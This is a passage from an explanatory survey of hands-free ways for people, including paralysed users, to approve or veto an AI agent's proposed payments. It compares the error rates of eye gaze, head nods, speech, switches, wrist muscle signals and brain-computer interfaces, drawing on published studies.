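The definition of a dwell also matters. Namnakani and colleagues' software starts a timer when gaze enters a target and continues as long as at least 70% of the measured points stay inside. Shishkin and colleagues instead required the gaze to stay within a range of 2° in each direction. Suppose a designer writes "Pay 480 euros to the plumber" on the yes target. At a typical reading speed of about four words a second, the woman needs 1.5 seconds to read it. Under the 70% rule, a one-second dwell would approve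 the payment before she finished reading. Her eye movements along the text would usually reset the timer under the 2° rule. It is safer to put only the word "yes" on the target and everything she has to read somewhere else.

### Moving targets, blinks and gestures

Other techniques require the eyes to do something they rarely do while reading. In *The interplay of user preference and precision in different gaze-based interaction methods*, Severitt, Castner and Wahl (2025) compared dwell with three alternatives in a virtual-reality game where players had to find and destroy the correct target.

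| Method | Average time to select the correct target | Wrong selections over all rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell | 2.05 s | 171 |
| Gaze with head direction | 2.14 s | 73 |
| Gaze with a nod | 1.99 s | 114 |
| Following a moving target | 2.67 s | 21 |

Smooth pursuit, in which the user's eyes follow a moving target, was the slowest method but caused about an eighth as many wrong selections as dwell. People can hardly move their eyes smoothly without something moving to follow, so the movement is strong evidence that they are watching that particular object. The decoder compares the gaze path with each target's path over a short period and selects the target with the highest correlation. A constant tracking error, such as a two-degree shift of the whole path, does not change the correlation. For a yes-or-no question, a designer can move the two words in opposite directions, so that a gaze path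 that matches one is the reverse of the other.

Pursuit does less well on a phone in a moving hand. In *GazeBlend* (2025), people navigated on a phone with one eye technique and selected with another. When they were seated, dwell paired with gaze gestures had an error rate of about 10%, lower than any pairing that included pursuit. When they walked, even one of the more accurate pairings had an error rate of about 32%. The ranking by speed also varies, since Namnakani and colleagues cite an earlier phone study in which pursuit was fastest. Headset results are therefore a poor guide to which technique will work on a hand-held screen.

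A **gaze gesture** is a deliberate pattern of eye movements, such as a glance to the left edge of the screen and back. Like pursuit, it depends on the relative movement of the eyes rather than the exact point of gaze, so it tolerates poor calibration. A single eye jump takes less than a tenth of a second, so a simple two-stroke gesture might take about half a second, including the pause between strokes. But people's eyes jump constantly as they look around, so a gesture has to be unusual enough to stand out, and more unusual gestures require more memory and practice. The 10% error rate in *GazeBlend* applies to gestures and dwell together, so it doesn't measure the reliability of a yes-or-no gesture alone.

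**Deliberate blinks** can be confused with natural ones. People blink around 15 times a minute, so the woman would blink two or three times in a ten-second answering period even if she gave no answer. The decoder therefore has to require a longer blink, a double blink or a wink. The pupil is also hidden while the eye is closed, so the decoder has to rely on the last gaze position before the blink. *A Hands-free Spatial Selection and Interaction Technique using Gaze and Blink Input* (2025) compares blinking with pinching two fingers together to confirm a target. Completion times did not differ significantly, but blinking caused significantly more selection errors. The researchers suspected involuntary blinks and added a blink-prediction method to reduce the errors.

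### Pointing with the eyes and confirming with something else

If looking is ambiguous, the system can use gaze only to identify the target and wait for a different signal to confirm it. In Severitt and colleagues' game, adding head direction reduced wrong selections from 171 to 73, and adding a nod reduced them to 114, with almost no change in speed. However, a second signal does not always make selection faster or easier. When Namnakani and colleagues let people look at a phone target and tap anywhere on the screen, selections took as long as with dwell, and people carrying bags failed to complete more than a fifth of them within five seconds.

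Someone who can't tap, pinch or nod might confirm with a brain signal. In *NeuroGaze*, Coutray, Barbel and colleagues (2025) tested this with consumer equipment, a Meta Quest Pro headset with eye tracking and an Emotiv headset with 14 EEG electrodes. Twenty healthy adults stood among 144 virtual cubes and selected the 12 that turned red, using a hand-held controller, gaze with a pinch, or gaze with an EEG command. To give the EEG command, they imagined pulling the cube towards them. The software had learned to distinguish this from a relaxed state during 20 training repetitions of each.

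| | Controller | Gaze plus pinch | Gaze plus EEG command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for 12 targets | 9.25 s | 15.02 s | 29.23 s |
| Time per target | 0.8 s | 1.3 s | 2.4 s |
| Average number of errors | 4.15 | 5.30 | 2.25 |
| Total workload | 19.30 | 20.10 | 15.75 |
| Physical demand | 3.85 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| Time pressure | 4.35 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The EEG version was by far the slowest and had the fewest errors, although only the difference from gaze plus pinch was statistically significant. Total workload, the sum of questionnaire ratings for six kinds of strain, did not differ significantly between versions, but participants rated the EEG version as less physically demanding than gaze plus pinch and less hurried than either alternative. Half of them ranked it first, but some complained about wearing two headsets at once.

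Coutray and colleagues warn against using the table to rank input methods by speed. A controller button responds instantly, a pinch needs camera processing, and the EEG command adds several processing steps and a cautious threshold, so the times include delays unrelated to the user. They attribute the low error count mostly to people working more slowly rather than to better information from the brain. The study had no dwell condition, so it does not show whether holding the gaze on each cube for a second or more would have reduced errors as much without an EEG headset.

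The error counts are also hard to apply to payments. They combine missed targets with accidental selections, which have very different consequences at an approval gate. If the counts refer to one round of 12 targets, as the description of the measure suggests, participants made nearly one error for every five targets even with the EEG version. None of them had a motor impairment, so the study can't show how well such a system would work for the people who need it most.

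### The brain signal before an expected event

Imagining a pull takes more effort than just looking, so several researchers have searched for a brain signal that already accompanies an intentional look. The main candidate is the **stimulus-preceding negativity** (SPN), a slow negative shift in the EEG that builds up while a person waits for an event that matters to them. If the woman looks at "yes" and expects the payment to go through, her brain might produce a stronger SPN than if she were just reading the word.

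Shishkin and colleagues found a wave similar to the SPN in all eight of their players. It was prominent when the players looked at the board to make a move, and weak or absent when their gaze had no effect. Reddy and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Eye-Brain-Computer Interface*, studied the SPN as a way to confirm gaze selections in virtual reality. But in both experiments, people who intended to select something also knew that the system would respond, so the signal might have come from expecting a response rather than from the intention to select.

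*Anticipation Before Action* (Chiossi, Imamaliyev and colleagues, 2026) compared looking at an icon to select it with looking only to observe it. Twenty-eight people wore a cap with 64 EEG electrodes and a mixed-reality headset, which overlays digital objects on a view of the room. Before each trial, they read which task to do. Both tasks involved looking at the icon for 750 milliseconds, so their eyes did the same thing. In some trials, a brief visual signal confirmed that the system had registered the look. Selecting an icon opened an app, edited a document or controlled a video, while observing one had no such effect.

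The results complicate the idea that the SPN marks intention. Chiossi and colleagues report in their summary that the signal was strongest when people observed without expecting feedback, and they conclude that it reflects uncertainty about what will happen next. But the coefficients of their statistical model imply that it was strongest when people selected with feedback, at an average of −8.2 microvolts, compared with −7.7 for selecting without feedback, −7.7 for observing without it and −7.2 for observing with it. In both the summary and the coefficients, feedback weakened the signal when people were only observing. Intention and feedback together explained only about 0.1% of the variation in amplitude.

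Neural networks could extract more information from the full recording than from amplitude alone. When Chiossi and colleagues trained a separate network for each person, the best type distinguished selecting from observing with 78.4% accuracy on average. They also report a range of 75% to 97% across participants, but that network must have fallen below 75% for some people, because its average was 78.4% with a standard deviation of nine points. The best network reached 69.2% on a test group of about three people whose data was not used in training. The two averages correspond to about 0.25 and 0.11 bits per look by Wolpaw's formula.

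The lower figure may be more informative. Selecting and observing were in separate blocks of trials, and EEG recordings drift over time, so a network trained and tested on the same person's blocks could have learned some of that drift instead of the person's intention. The researchers also calculated both figures from recordings afterwards, so nobody has yet shown that the method works while a person is using it.

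Shishkin and colleagues' data allow a direct comparison with dwell. When they set their EEG classifier to reject about 90% of the looks that were not commands, it recognised 38% of the looks at the button. Of the 159 unintended looks longer than half a second, it would have let through about 16. A one-second dwell with no EEG let through 11. They planned to combine the two, so that a user whose look the EEG missed could keep looking until the longer dwell took effect. Adding the EEG in this way would make roughly four in ten selections half a second faster but more than double the accidental ones. That trade-off might be acceptable in a game, but hardly for a bank transfer.

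Chiossi and colleagues propose a more cautious use, in which the system could require a longer dwell or ask for explicit confirmation if the EEG suggests uncertainty. They admit that "I am about to act" and "I don't know what will happen" can produce similar signals, which is a strong reason not to treat the SPN as a yes. But they also propose that the system could act immediately, with a short time to undo, when the signal suggests confidence. This would be risky for an irreversible payment.

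### When the eyes or the tracker fail

Most of these figures come from favourable conditions. Shishkin and colleagues' players rested their chins and foreheads on a support and recalibrated the tracker before every game. Namnakani and colleagues' participants walked indoors under controlled lighting. At home, spectacle lenses create extra reflections that software can mistake for the glint, and frames can hide part of the pupil. Sunlight contains infrared light that can drown out the tracker's own, and it makes people squint. The calibration also stops being accurate when a headset slips or a carer adjusts the pillow.

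Frequent recalibration takes time, and a user who cannot move her arms must be able to start it without help. Before an important question, the system could check whether recalibration is necessary by showing a dot at a known position and measuring how far the estimated gaze is from it. With the 4° targets described earlier, an error of more than 2° would mean the tracker needs recalibrating before she answers.

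Eyes also tire. Chiossi and colleagues cite studies in which people reported less strain when they used gaze only to point than when they also used it to select. If someone can confirm only by gaze, the practical remedy is to ask them fewer questions.

Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. It usually spares eye movement for a long time, but in the late stages some patients can no longer direct their gaze reliably enough to answer with their eyes. Switching to a brain-computer interface may not help, because many of the fastest ones detect which flickering object the user is looking at. Shishkin and colleagues point out that these systems perform much worse for severely paralysed people with poor gaze control. *Towards gaze-independent c-VEP BCI* (2024) describes a pilot system designed with people with ALS in mind. The user keeps looking at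 a central point while paying attention to a flickering stimulus on the left or right. The two choices could stand for yes and no.

For people who can still use their eyes, the remaining difficulty is that they need them both to read the proposal and to answer it. The puzzle game suggests a workable sequence. The agent shows the payee, the amount and the reason while gaze control is off, so the woman can read and reread them for as long as she needs. When she is ready, she looks at a separate "answer" button, which activates the yes and no targets. Shishkin and colleagues' players, who had to switch control on in this way for each move, reported between one and four errors per session, in which they made about 800 deliberate looks on average. The extra look adds a second or two to each answer. In a veto window, reading and the extra look both use up the time she has to object, because she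 can't look at "no" while she is still checking the amount. The agent could read the proposal aloud instead, which would free her eyes for the answer, but she would have to remember the details.

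## Answering with the head, muscles, breath or voice

Five of the ten people who tried Lee and colleagues' headset prototype said gaze selection sometimes interfered with reading, so they looked away to avoid choosing something by accident. Someone who answers with a nod or a spoken word can keep looking at the amount. The woman in the plumber example can probably still nod and speak, because the nerves that serve the face and upper neck branch off above many of the injuries that paralyse the arms.

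### Nods and head shakes

Earbuds, smart glasses and headsets usually contain an inertial measurement unit, a chip that combines an accelerometer with a gyroscope. The gyroscope measures how fast the head is turning around each of three axes. A nod turns it around the axis through the ears (pitch), and a shake turns it around the vertical axis (yaw). The decoder can therefore tell yes from no by checking which axis the head is turning back and forth around.

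Lee and colleagues' software confirms a gesture when the head reverses direction three or four times within a fixed period, and ignores any movement below 0.05 radians (about 3°) per frame. Moving the head down, up, down and up again involves three reversals, so a single dip to look at the floor does not count as a yes. At two nods a second, an answer takes about a second. For questions with several options, the user tilts their head at least 17° to the left or right, or 23° backwards.

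Detecting a tilt requires measuring the head's angle, which is harder than detecting a reversal. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) lists FaceOri, a system that estimates this angle from inaudible chirps picked up by earbud microphones, with errors of 3.7° in yaw and 5.8° in pitch. Errors of that size would rarely make a level head register as a 23° tilt. Many of the other earbud gestures in the survey require a hand on or near the ear or face, so their accuracy figures don't apply to hands-free answers.

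Apple sells the most familiar system for answering by nodding or shaking the head. Apple's *AirPods introduce convenient ways to communicate and interact* (2024) announced that AirPods Pro wearers could answer Siri, its voice assistant, this way, with a machine-learning model on the earbuds' chip detecting the movement. According to Apple's *Announce Notifications with Siri on AirPods or Beats*, a nod accepts a call or starts a reply to a message, and a shake declines the call or dismisses the message. The user must first turn on the features that make Siri announce calls and notifications, so a nod answers something Siri has just said. Apple's *Use Siri with AirPods* lists AirPods 4, AirPods Pro 2 and AirPods Pro 3 as compatible. The 2024 announcement gives no error rates. A misread nod does little harm when it only accepts a call, so the feature's presence in a popular product is weak evidence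 that it is reliable enough to protect a bank account.

Training data can also make nods look easier to recognise than they are. *Multi-Frequency Federated Learning for Human Activity Recognition Using Head-Worn Sensors* (2025) uses recordings from earbuds whose wearers performed seven scripted activities for three minutes each, including nodding, head shaking, and speaking while walking. The wearers varied the strength and spacing of their nods, which makes the data more realistic, but three minutes of nodding still gives a decoder far more data than a one-second answer. Walking also makes the head bob about twice a second, close to the rhythm of a nod.

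### A nod of attention is not consent

Even a correctly recognised nod may not mean yes. People also nod to show that they are listening, often several times a minute. If the agent reads the invoice aloud, the woman may nod at "the plumber came on Tuesday" before she has heard the amount. The gesture for yes also varies between cultures. In Bulgaria, for example, many people shake their heads.

The agent can avoid some of these mistakes by ignoring nods until it has finished speaking. A stricter method is to require a signal before the command, one that people rarely make by accident. *VergeIO* (2025) tested this on glasses that take commands from vergence, the inward or outward turn of the eyes to focus on something nearer or farther away. Six people wore the glasses while reading, while eating, and while walking and talking. The researchers counted the short stretches of recording in which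 the system wrongly detected a command, then added a rule that wearers must raise their eyebrows to switch the system on.

| Activity | False detections without the brow raise | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Eating while using a phone or watching a film | 2.43% | 0.005% |
| Walking while talking | 1.45% | 0% |
| Reading on a computer | 0.50% | 0.015% |

The improvement is large, but the recordings were short. Each person spent about 11 minutes on each activity, so the walking figure would rest on about 67 minutes if the second evaluation was as long as the first. Even with zero errors in 67 minutes, the true rate could be as high as about 2.7 an hour. The same approach should work for nods, since a raised eyebrow followed by a nod is much rarer in conversation than a nod alone. But the extra movement takes time, and the decoder can miss it.

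### Questions that a nod can answer

A nod is useful only if the agent has reduced its proposal to something the user can answer with a nod. Lee and colleagues built their prototype, Sensible Agent, around this step. They first asked 40 people to imagine everyday situations, such as choosing from a menu or shopping in a hurry, and describe what help they would want. Across 937 answers, people chose a multiple-choice question 42% of the time, a yes-or-no question 36% and a single icon 22%. They chose multiple choice half the time in unfamiliar situations, and yes-or-no 48% of the time under time pressure.

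The prototype gives a language model an image of the scene, a description of the situation and six examples from the survey. The model decides what to offer, which of the three formats to use and whether to show the question, speak it or both. In a noisy place, the software turns off voice input. If it has only spoken the question, it turns off gaze selection because there is nothing to look at. In 20 trials, the model took an average of 6.2 seconds to produce a question.

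Ten Google employees aged 24 to 36, all of whom had used such headsets before, compared the prototype with an assistant they had to ask aloud for help. They went through staged scenes in a museum, a gym and a kitchen, and 360° videos of a restaurant, a bus and a grocery store. An experimenter started each system at the right moment.

| | Sensible Agent | Spoken requests |
|---|---|---|
| Effort (0 to 100) | 20.3 | 67.2 |
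| Mental demand (0 to 100) | 21.1 | 65.0 |
| Preference (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 81.3 | 76.7 |
| Time per interaction | 28.5 s | 16.4 s |

The differences in effort, mental demand, preference and time were statistically significant, but the difference in usability was not. With the comparison assistant, people had to think of a request and put it into words, while with Sensible Agent they only had to respond to a suggestion, which they could also do by voice. The experiment therefore mainly compares answering with asking, and the large gap in effort should not be credited to nodding. An approval gate always prompts the user for an answer, so the woman would get much of this benefit whether she nodded or spoke.

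Six of the ten participants switched to head gestures or speech in scenes where they held a dumbbell or handled ingredients. Two preferred head gestures because they already knew them from products such as AirPods. Three wanted some light confirmation that the system had recognised their answer. None of the scenes involved high stakes, and the evaluation measured effort, preference and time, but not how often the software misread a nod.

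### Saying yes, no and stop

A microphone measures changes in air pressure, and a speech recogniser converts them into words. Yes, no and stop sound very different, so a modern recogniser seldom confuses them in a quiet room. Deciding whether a word was meant for the agent is harder.

Lee and colleagues limited their recogniser to the words "yes", "no", "one", "two" and "three". It accepts a term only if its own confidence score reaches 0.7 and the term appears as a separate word in the transcript, so "phone" does not count as "one". The separate-word rule does not exclude phrases that use the word with a different meaning, such as "No problem, go ahead" or "there's no hurry". The microphone also picks up a "yes" spoken to someone at the door.

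For users who would rather hum than speak, the prototype has a second classifier that distinguishes an affirmative "uh-huh" from a negative "mm-mm". The researchers trained it on only 30 recordings of each sound and 120 of background noise. The two sounds are much more alike than "yes" and "no", differing mostly in melody and in a brief catch or puff of breath. Someone who hums while cooking might also trigger the classifier by accident.

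A short word takes about half a second to say, but the recogniser has to wait for a pause to know that the sentence is over. The system should wait for that pause before accepting an approval, because "yes" may be the start of "yes, but from the other account". An interrupt is more urgent, so the system should act on "stop" as soon as it detects the word, even though speech from a television will sometimes trigger a false halt. The agent's own voice can also cause false triggers. If it reads out "say yes to pay the plumber", the recogniser will detect a "yes" unless the software subtracts the agent's speech from the microphone signal.

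Speech is also the easiest of these channels for other people to trigger. A visitor, a radio or a recording of the user can produce a clear "yes" from across the room. Recognising the word does not prove that the user said it. A less common phrase, such as "pay the plumber 480", at least makes an accidental match unlikely and ties the answer to a particular proposal.

Whispering can separate words meant for the agent from ordinary conversation. Lee and colleagues describe DualVoice, a system by Jun Rekimoto that distinguishes whispers from normal speech, so a user can whisper commands and speak everything else aloud. Whispering an answer is also less conspicuous in public, but background noise masks a whisper more easily than normal speech.

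Many people who cannot use their hands also have trouble speaking. ALS often slurs speech, and a ventilator can interrupt a sentence. Speech recognisers trained on typical voices make more errors with such speech. A user who can make only two distinguishable sounds could still answer yes or no if the designer trains the decoder on those sounds instead of on words.

### Silent speech and the jaw

Silent speech means forming words without voicing them. Electrodes on the cheeks, jaw or throat can record the muscle activity, a camera can watch the lips, or a sensor in the mouth can track the tongue. A decoder learns which pattern goes with each word. A yes-or-no channel needs only two words, so the designer can choose a pair that move the mouth very differently. Lee and colleagues note that systems that read the tongue, lips or teeth often need specialised hardware, so they are further from everyday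 use than systems that detect a nod.

Silent speech keeps the answer private and removes the problem of background noise, but talking or eating can still trigger it by accident because they use the same muscles. *Earinter* (2026), which uses earbuds to detect chewing from vibrations in the bones of the head and slow down fast eaters, gives an idea of how serious this problem is. When ten people wore the earbuds without eating, conversation caused 2.5 false detections a minute and reading aloud caused 3.9. At the rate for conversation, a ten-second answering period would have about a one-in-three chance of a false detection.

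The detector was designed to detect chewing rather than a deliberate answer, so a clearer jaw signal might work better. The researchers also advise people to start the system only at mealtimes, which limits the number of false detections in practice. There were no false detections when participants listened to someone else talking, which is encouraging for spoken answers too. A bone-conduction sensor reacts mainly to its wearer's own voice and movements, so a system could exclude a "yes" from a television by requiring the word to appear in both the microphone signal and the bone signal.

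### Switches, breath tubes and pedals

People with severe disabilities have long used single switches. A switch closes an electrical circuit when the user presses it with whatever part of the body she controls best, such as her cheek, chin, knee or toe. The electronics don't have to recognise a pattern, so they rarely misread a firm press. Errors come mainly from tremor, fatigue, poor timing, or a switch that has slipped out of reach. Software can ignore very short presses and repeated presses in quick succession, but this adds a small delay.

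A single switch provides only one signal, so it needs a code to distinguish yes from no. The system can count one press as yes and two as no, but then missing a weak second press turns a no into a yes. Using two presses for yes and one for no is safer, because a missed second press then turns a yes into a no.

Another convention is **scanning**, in which the system highlights the options in turn and the user presses when it reaches the one she wants. Suppose it asks her to approve a payment, highlighting "yes" for two seconds and then "no" for two seconds. If she wants to pay but presses late, the system registers "no" and the payment is delayed. If the scan returns straight to "yes" after "no", a late refusal becomes an approval. A two-second blank after "no" prevents this, because the late press then selects nothing. The blank brings the full cycle to six seconds, and she may have to wait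 for most of it if she misses her option.

A **sip-and-puff** device uses a sensor to measure the pressure in a tube that the user holds in their mouth. Blowing raises the pressure and sucking lowers it. The decoder reads a large rise as yes and a large fall as no, and ignores small changes. Only an unusual fault would turn one answer into the other, but the user can still mix them up. The user needs a good lip seal and enough control of their breath or cheeks, and someone has to keep the tube clean and within reach. When the tube is out of the user's mouth, the pressure does not change, so the system receives no answer.

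A **foot pedal** is a switch for people whose hands are busy but whose feet are free. Surgeons and transcriptionists have used pedals for decades. The man kneading dough could have one pedal for yes and another for no, far enough apart that he would not press both. The pedals would work only while he stood at the counter, and he could step on one by accident. For people who are walking, Lee and colleagues describe experiments that use steps without a pedal. In one, a headset shows the options as parallel lanes on the ground, and the user chooses by moving sideways into a lane. In another, she deliberately changes the length of her stride or the way her foot lands.

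### Reading muscle signals at the wrist

Electromyography can detect an answer before it becomes a visible movement. Each nerve cell that controls a muscle connects to a group of muscle fibres, and together they form a motor unit. When the nerve cell fires, the fibres produce a brief electrical pulse just before they pull. Electrodes on the skin record the sum of the pulses from many motor units. The muscles that bend the fingers lie largely in the forearm, so a band around the wrist can pick up a pinch or a thumb movement without a glove, a camera or anything in the hand.

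*A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction* (Kaifosh and Reardon, 2025) describes such a band, developed at Meta. It has 48 electrode pins that form 16 channels and takes 2,000 readings a second. In one participant who made very slight thumb and little-finger contractions, it picked up pulses that probably came from single motor units. This suggests a person could answer with almost no movement. The decoder tested with users, however, recognised complete gestures: thumb taps, thumb swipes in four directions, and pinches with the index or middle finger.

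Earlier muscle decoders needed calibration for each person, because wrists, electrode positions and movement habits differ. Kaifosh and Reardon showed this by training a separate decoder for each of 100 people. For 98% of them, their own decoder worked better than any of the other 99. To solve the problem, the team trained one neural network on data from 4,900 people, who performed the gestures in many arm positions. About a third of the data contained no valid gesture and came from people snapping their fingers, typing or doing other things the decoder should ignore. The first layer of the network detects short electrical waveforms, and later layers combine them over time and become progressively less sensitive to who is wearing the band and how it sits.

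Twenty-four people who had never used the decoder then steered through a grid on a screen with these gestures. They had a practice round first, and some needed coaching later. Everyone completed the task, at a median of 0.88 gestures a second, compared with 1.45 for another group using a game controller. For each prompted gesture, the system's first detection was correct 89% to 95% of the time.

A yes-or-no channel can use just two of the seven gestures, and some pairs are much safer than others. The published error table shows how often the system mistook one gesture for its opposite.

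| Yes / no | Yes correctly read | Yes read as no | No correctly read | No read as yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumb swipe up / down | 93% | 0% | 93% | 0.1% |
| Thumb swipe right / left | 95% | 0.2% | 92% | 0.1% |
| Index / middle finger pinch | 89% | 5.7% | 93% | 2.6% |

If the woman's agent used pinches, about one refusal in 38 would be read as an approval, compared with about one in 1,000 for vertical thumb swipes. Most of the other misread swipes were read as a third gesture. A payment gate could treat that gesture as no answer and ask again. These rates include cases where users made the wrong gesture. They leave out gestures that the decoder never registered, since each row of the table adds up to about 100%.

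The task also called for one gesture after another, so it does not show how often the band would register an answer that nobody gave. This matters for the man with the dough because the band, though it frees his hand from a device, still uses hand and forearm muscles that are already at work. He would probably have to stop kneading for a second to make a clean swipe. Someone gripping two heavy bags would have the same difficulty. In *HI-GVF*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) propose muscle signals for people who direct firefighting robots while their hands hold other equipment, and tried a wristband alongside eye tracking and a brain-computer interface. Researchers at MIT have combined muscle gestures with the brain's response to errors.

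### What muscle signals offer people with paralysis

A muscle decoder can help a paralysed person only if some nerve signals still reach a muscle. After a partial spinal injury or a stroke, a few motor units may respond even though the hand does not visibly move. If the connection is completely severed, a wristband has no deliberate signal to read, but spasms can still produce electrical activity that looks like one.

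Kaifosh and Reardon trained their decoder on able-bodied people and write that it is unclear whether it will work for clinical populations, although they call early work promising. They suggest retraining it for individuals when the general version fails. The best evidence for that approach comes from their handwriting decoder, whose median performance improved by 16% with 20 minutes of extra data from each new user. These users were also able-bodied, and those who had started with the most errors gained the most.

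Other groups have built systems for patients from the start. *MyoGestic* uses a bracelet with 32 electrodes for people who have lost hand function through damage to the nervous system. After years without movement, many find it hard even to attempt a particular gesture. The screen therefore shows two hands, one making the movement to copy and the other showing the decoder's estimate of what they attempted. The second hand gives them the feedback that their own hand no longer provides. In *Decoding hand and wrist movement intention from chronic stroke survivors with hemiparesis*, Meyers, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) used a forearm sleeve with 150 electrodes to read attempted movements in people whom a stroke had weakened on one side. These people may still be able to answer yes or no with their other hand, so the sleeve is more useful for controlling a device that moves the weak one.

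For someone whose arms are completely paralysed, the face is a better source of muscle signals. Lu and Zhou (2019), in *Hands-Free Human-Computer Interface Based on Facial Myoelectric Pattern Recognition*, placed four muscle sensors on the face and trained a decoder to recognise five facial movements, which controlled a cursor and its clicks. The ten people who tested it had no disability. The woman in the example would need only two movements, such as clenching her jaw and raising an eyebrow, but she also makes these movements when she eats, talks or is surprised.

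### Choosing between the channels

The channels fail in different places, so the best choice depends on where the user is and who else is there.

| Channel | Everyday causes of a false answer | Can someone else trigger it? | In public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nod or shake | Conversation, walking, looking around | Rarely, if the user wears the sensor | Discreet |
| Spoken word | Talking to others, background speech | Yes, also with a recording | Others hear the answer |
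| Silent speech or jaw movement | Talking, chewing | Rarely | Discreet, but may need visible electrodes |
| Switch or pedal | Tremor, bumps, bad timing | Yes, by pressing it | Usually discreet |
| Sip-and-puff | Coughing or talking into the tube | Rarely | The tube is visible |
| Muscle signals at the wrist | Gripping, typing, spasms | Rarely | Discreet |

Social acceptability can determine whether people use a channel at all. In Lee and colleagues' workshop, five of the 12 participants suggested head gestures, and one of them liked being able to nod "without anyone noticing". Four suggested whispers or hums. Three proposed that the agent treat carrying on with the current task as agreement. That would suit a recipe suggestion but not a payment, because a user who gave no answer would have approved it.

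Using two channels together can reduce errors, but the signals may conflict. Two of the workshop participants pointed out that a person may nod without meaning to while saying "no". They suggested that the system weigh each signal by its reliability in the situation, for example by giving speech less weight in a noisy street. This is reasonable for choosing a song, but when speech counts for less, an accidental nod could override a spoken refusal. An agent about to send 480 euros should therefore hold the payment and ask again if the signals conflict.

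## Brain signals given on purpose

Looks, nods, words and switch presses all need at least one muscle that the user controls. A brain-computer interface can work without them. The designer assigns a mental task to each answer, such as counting flashes or trying to close a hand, and the decoder detects the task, not the answer itself. If the woman in the plumber example agrees to the payment but doesn't perform the task, the decoder can't detect her agreement.

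### Counting flashes

The **P300** is a small rise in scalp voltage roughly 300 milliseconds after a person notices a rare event they have been waiting for. To answer a question, the user watches a screen flash the words "yes" and "no" in random order and silently counts the flashes of the word they want. Those flashes evoke a P300, while the others evoke a weaker response or none. The decoder compares the EEG after each word's flashes and picks the word with the stronger P300.

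One flash is rarely enough to detect a P300, because the signal measures only a few microvolts and unrelated brain activity is usually several times larger. Averaging over n flashes shrinks the unrelated activity by a factor of √n, so 16 flashes reduce it to a quarter. A screen with only two words also tends to produce a weaker P300, because each word accounts for half of the flashes and neither is rare. Designers can make each flash rarer by adding options such as "ask me later" and "call someone". If four options take turns at four flashes a second, flashing each one 16 times takes 16 seconds.

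People with ALS have used P300 spellers with 65% to 100% accuracy, producing 1.2 to 6 correct characters a minute, or one every 10 to 50 seconds, according to studies cited in *A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* (Candrea, Shah and colleagues, 2024). A yes or no should be faster, because a screen with four options needs fewer flashes than a keyboard.

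People who can't direct their gaze can listen for a particular sound instead. *The WIN-speller* (Kleih, Herweg and colleagues, 2015) tested an auditory speller on 11 healthy volunteers and four people with motor impairments. The healthy volunteers averaged 84% accuracy. Three of the four people with impairments reached 80% or more, but the fourth could not communicate with the speller.

### Looking at a flickering target

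A light that flickers 10 times a second makes the visual cortex respond at the same rate, a response called a **steady-state visual evoked potential**. A designer can make "yes" flicker 10 times a second and "no" 12 times, and the user answers by looking at one. The decoder compares the EEG from the back of the head with reference waves at both rates and picks the better match. Two seconds of EEG contain 20 cycles for "yes" or 24 for "no", which is enough to tell them apart in most people.

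Candrea and colleagues note that decoders for visual responses may need little or no training data from the user, and that the estimated spelling speed of these decoders is close to that of the group's own implant, about ten characters a minute. In healthy users, the fastest flicker spellers have exceeded 300 bits per minute, but they had dozens of flickering keys. With two targets, a perfect decoder that took two seconds per answer would deliver 30 bits per minute.

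The user normally has to look at the target, and an eye tracker could detect this without electrodes. Flicker is also tiring to watch, and some rates can trigger seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy.

### Imagining a movement

At rest, the brain areas that control movement produce a rhythm of about 8 to 12 cycles a second. This rhythm weakens when a person moves or imagines moving, and for hand movements the change is clearest on the opposite side of the head. The woman could imagine squeezing her right hand for yes and moving her feet for no. She could keep looking at the invoice, and the system would not have to flash anything at her.

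The price is practice. McFarland and colleagues' cursor users, who controlled this kind of rhythm, trained for months and still varied widely.

The table gives rough ranges for healthy users who wear scalp electrodes and choose between two answers. The bit rates come from Wolpaw's formula, applied to the slowest time with the lowest accuracy and to the fastest time with the highest accuracy.

| Mental task | Time per answer | Accuracy | Bits per minute |
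|---|---|---|---|
| Counting flashes | 5–15 s | 80–95% | 1–9 |
| Looking at a flicker | 2–5 s | 85–98% | 5–26 |
| Imagining a movement | 4–8 s | 65–90% | 0.5–8 |

Some people stay below these ranges however hard they try. Researchers commonly estimate that 15% to 30% of people can't gain reliable control by imagining movements. In some, the relevant patch of cortex lies in a fold that faces the wrong way, so little of its voltage reaches the electrodes. Others have a weak resting rhythm, which leaves little to suppress. Others picture the hand from outside instead of imagining how the movement feels, which activates the movement areas less. Coaching can help with imagery but not with anatomy, so it makes sense to try another signal before concluding that someone cannot use a BCI.

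### Recognising that no answer is meant

A decoder that only compares yes with no will always output one of them, even while the user is asleep. It needs a third output for the **idle state**, in which the user is not giving a command. For flashes and flicker, the designer can require the stronger response to exceed a minimum and to lead the other by a clear margin. For imagined movement, the designer must also train the decoder on recordings of rest so that it can recognize the idle state.

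Rest is quieter in a laboratory than at home. The man in Candrea and colleagues' study sat still and looked at a cross on the screen between his training attempts. At home, people also swallow, laugh and worry while resting, and a decoder trained without examples of these may misclassify them as commands.

*Don't put words in my mouth* warns that hearing other people talk can also cause false activations in implanted systems. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) found a likely reason in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They recorded from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and face while a woman who had had a stroke listened to seven words. From those recordings alone, they could identify the word she was hearing 92% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. If an agent asks aloud "Shall I pay, yes or no?", a speech implant might therefore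 pick up the agent's words from the listener's brain. As with nods, the system should ignore the implant until the agent has finished speaking.

### How an attempted movement becomes a click

The skull blurs and weakens brain signals, so electrodes beneath it can record much more detail. Some implants have fine needles that enter the cortex and record the firing of individual neurons or small groups of them. Others rest on the cortex's surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG) or sit in a blood vessel. Users generally attempt a movement instead of just imagining it, even if they can no longer move the limb.

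Candrea and colleagues placed 128 surface electrodes over the brain's movement and touch areas in a 61-year-old man with ALS, who could still partly close his fingers. To click, he attempted a brief grasp. Every 100 milliseconds, software measured the strength of activity between 110 and 170 cycles a second at each electrode. A neural network used the latest second of measurements to classify the moment as "rest" or "grasp". The system registered a click when enough of the last seven classifications were "grasp". It then ignored further clicks for one second so that one attempt could not count twice.

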